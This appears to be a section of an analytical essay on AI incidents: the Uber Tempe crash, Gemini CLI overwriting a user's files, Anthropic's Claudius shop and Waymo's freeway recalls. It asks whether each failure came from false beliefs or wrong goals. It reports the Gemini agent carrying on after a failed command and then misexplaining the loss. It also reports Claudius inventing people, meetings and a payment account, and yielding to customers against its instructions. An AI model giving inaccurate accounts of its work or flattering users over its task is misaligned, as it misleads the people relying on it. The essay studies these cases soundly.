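Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, but a real-world incident usually happens only once. Investigators have to infer what the system represented at the time from logs, messages and damage. These records vary widely in quality. A test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 logged its predictions several times a second, whereas most of what we know about a coding agent that destroyed a user's files in 2025 comes from the user and the agent's apology.

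### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Experimental self-driving software was controlling the car, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also sets out the rules the software followed.

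The software had an explicit world model. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, however, the software ignored the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk meant to cross, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one:

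| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or other, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
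| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

For the first four seconds, the software represented the object as either stationary outside the car's lane or travelling alongside it, so driving on was sensible given that information. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it represented as a stationary object, which was also sensible. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

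The car then did not brake for a full second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began, and she had spent most of the previous five seconds looking down to where she kept her phone. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. The software was programmed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, rather than brake as hard as possible. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

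The wrong model and the braking rules both contributed, but the model failed first. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and by a rough calculation it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its braking limits. If it had predicted the woman's path correctly at that point, it would not have needed emergency braking. The braking rules then removed the last chance to limit the harm. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with an emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated how the system would have responded in 20 variations of the crash. With ideal sensors, it avoided the woman in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

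Anyone who knew the software's rules and was watching the classifications in the table could have predicted that the car would not brake in time. Before the evening of the crash, Uber's engineers could not have known that the classification would keep changing. But they could have worked out from the rules that the car might fail to anticipate someone crossing away from a crosswalk if it did not consistently recognise them as a pedestrian.

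The car's past behaviour would have been a poor guide because, as with the medical AI, a long record contained too little about the condition that mattered. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all its test locations, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

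The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. This finding is consistent with blaming the world model, because the NTSB was asking how people could have prevented the death, not how to predict the software's behaviour. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

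### A folder that did not exist

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked it to rename a folder and move the folder's contents into a new subfolder. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked.

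Moving the files would have been right if the folder had existed, but a move command typically treats the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file. If an agent moves files a, b and c to a missing folder called "new", the first command renames a to "new", the second overwrites it with b, and the third overwrites b with c, leaving only c. This fits the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which records that the moves reportedly overwrote all but one of Gupta's files.

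The agent explained the loss differently. *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601, quotes it as writing that the folder command "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". If the moves overwrote the files, the second part of this explanation is wrong. The agent inferred the explanation afterwards from the same commands that Gupta could see, not from a stored record of its earlier beliefs, so the explanation is only weak evidence of what those beliefs were.

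Anyone who knew that the agent believed the folder existed could have predicted its next commands almost word for word. To predict the damage, they would also have needed to know that the folder was missing, just as an observer must look at the real street to predict when the delivery robot will arrive. But nobody could have known about the false belief before the agent acted on it.

The agent might have had a poor procedure rather than a false belief about the folder, if it planned all its commands in advance and ran them without using the results. Either way, listing the contents of the directory before moving anything would have prevented the loss. The record contains no evidence that the agent wanted to destroy files. Chance is harder to rule out, because the same agent might notice the failed command nine times out of ten. A researcher could easily test this by making the command fail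 in a copy of the folder and repeating the request many times.

### The shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set it up. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money.

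Some of its mistakes look like sensible actions based on false beliefs. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

The discounts are harder to explain this way. Claudius offered Anthropic's employees 25 per cent off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, so nearly everyone got the discount. Claudius acknowledged this, calling it "an excellent point", and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have put pleasing the customer it was talking to ahead of profit. Or it may have failed to carry its decision over into later conversations, because its full history was too long to process at once and it had to rely on notes.

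Someone who knew only that Claudius's goal was profit would have predicted its behaviour badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius merely promised to keep the request in mind. Its customers soon learned to expect that it would give in to friendly pressure, and they talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods. They could predict this without knowing whether it gave in because of its goal, its beliefs or its memory.

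On 31 March 2025 Claudius began behaving in ways nobody had predicted. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah from Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff said it could not do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, made up a meeting in which security staff had told it that the whole thing was a joke, and returned to normal.

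If Claudius mistakenly represented itself as a person, its offer to deliver by hand was sensible, and anyone who knew of the mistake on the first evening could have expected similar behaviour the next day. But a language model can also play a fictional character without representing itself as that character, and Anthropic described the episode as role-play. The company says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Because the episode happened only once, chance could reasonably explain at least its timing.

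In the later phase of Project Vend (Anthropic, 2025), newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and its prompt required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. We would expect this if missing information had caused many of the losses, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

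Pressure from customers still worked. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Because it ran on the same model as Claudius, the two agents shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, these failures come more from the agents' goals than from their world models.

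Other failures were plainly factual mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for January's onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The chief executive cancelled the deal at once. This correction is better evidence of a false belief than the original mistake was, because an agent that simply wanted the deal would have had less reason to drop it.

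### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026 driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs closing the ramps. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo described these events in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

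Waymo wrote in the filing that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the first case, the closure is missing from the car's world model, and driving through at speed is sensible given that model. In the second, the car may enter the closure because it treats some other hazard as worse. Its world model could then be entirely correct, and the fault would lie in how it weighs dangers. Waymo stated that the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the signs, but it left both explanations open for the Bay Area.

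Two other Waymo recalls show that its cars can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane that might be impassable might slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights and then set off again too early. Waymo says in that filing that it designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so a rule that was useful elsewhere may have made them set off when they should have waited.

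Chance is a poor explanation for the freeway events as a whole, because 12 of the 13 in April and May happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Small differences in traffic may still determine which cars enter, and the filing does not give the number of cars that passed the closures correctly.

By 29 June Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless cars. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Even if the update had worked perfectly, it would not have shown which of the two faults was responsible, because Waymo corrected both together.

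The first software update did not work perfectly, and eight more closed-lane events occurred between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing a later recall notice, reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November and that a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates these last entries to 9 November, but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If these are the same event and the earlier date is right, it happened before the second update and is not evidence of whether that update worked.

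On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the Route 101 closure and a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and that safety problems had now forced it to halt them in California twice in 2026. Later in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, its only fix for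 the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

An observer who knew about the April and May events could have predicted more like them at closures that the software handled badly, but someone who relied on the first update would have been wrong. KataGo's defences against ring attacks failed in a similar way.

Waymo nevertheless claims, in a figure cited by Rivers, that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The freeway entries do not contradict this figure, which was already public in September, before the events of October and November. Waymo also says that the incidents cited by the regulator caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as serious crashes. A passenger can judge the risk of an ordinary trip from the crash figures, but someone who repairs freeways at night has more reason to look at the freeway incidents.

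The crash figure and the number of freeway entries are not enough to work out how often a car that meets a closure drives into it, because the recall reports do not give the number of closures the cars met. If Waymo gave, say, 500,000 rides a week, the 11 events between 1 October and 9 November would amount to about one for every 260,000 rides, but most rides never come near a closed freeway lane. The cars would have failed at one closure in 1,000 if they met 11,000 closures in that time, but at one in ten if they met 110, and these rates would call for very different forecasts.

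### Reasoning backwards to a world model

After almost any failure, someone can describe a false belief that would have made the action sensible. Rohin Shah's objection to coherence arguments applies here in a new form: just as any behaviour maximises some utility function, nearly any mistake is rational under some world model. Such an explanation is only informative if there is evidence for the belief apart from the mistake itself. The incidents differ mainly in how much of this evidence exists:

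| Incident | Separate evidence of what the system represented | Main rival to a wrong model | Test that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | classifications and predicted paths, logged at the time | braking rules | replay the log with her true path |
| Gemini CLI | the agent's explanation afterwards | running commands without using the results | make the folder command fail again, with a clear error message |
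| Claudius's discounts | its messages to customers | eagerness to please | keep its earlier decision in view and change nothing else |
| Waymo closures | Waymo's summary of its own review | wrong priorities among hazards | simulate the same closure without the other hazard |

The Tempe record is the strongest because the car recorded its predictions before the collision. It is also the oldest, and its software represented the road in human-chosen, readable categories. A language model has no comparable list of the objects it represents. Its written reasoning and notes may help, but they can leave out what drove its choice. The controlled tests for telling wrong beliefs from wrong goals therefore remain useful after an incident, if investigators can still run the same version of the system.

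Incident reports are a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command to create a folder fails in 1,000 sessions with a coding agent. In 990 of them the agent notices and tries again, and nobody writes about it. In the other ten it destroys files, and two of the users post about their loss. A reader would find only those two reports, although the agent handled the failure in 99 per cent of the sessions. The reports would also omit false beliefs that happened to do no harm, so they could make an agent's world model look either worse or better than it is.

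Different reporting rules make comparisons between systems even less reliable. Waymo has to file a report when it recalls its cars for a safety defect, whereas the Gemini CLI case became public because Gupta chose to describe it. Anthropic published its shop's failures voluntarily, and many of the shop's customers were employees trying to make the agent misbehave. Counting such reports would mostly measure how closely people watched each system and whether they had to report its failures.
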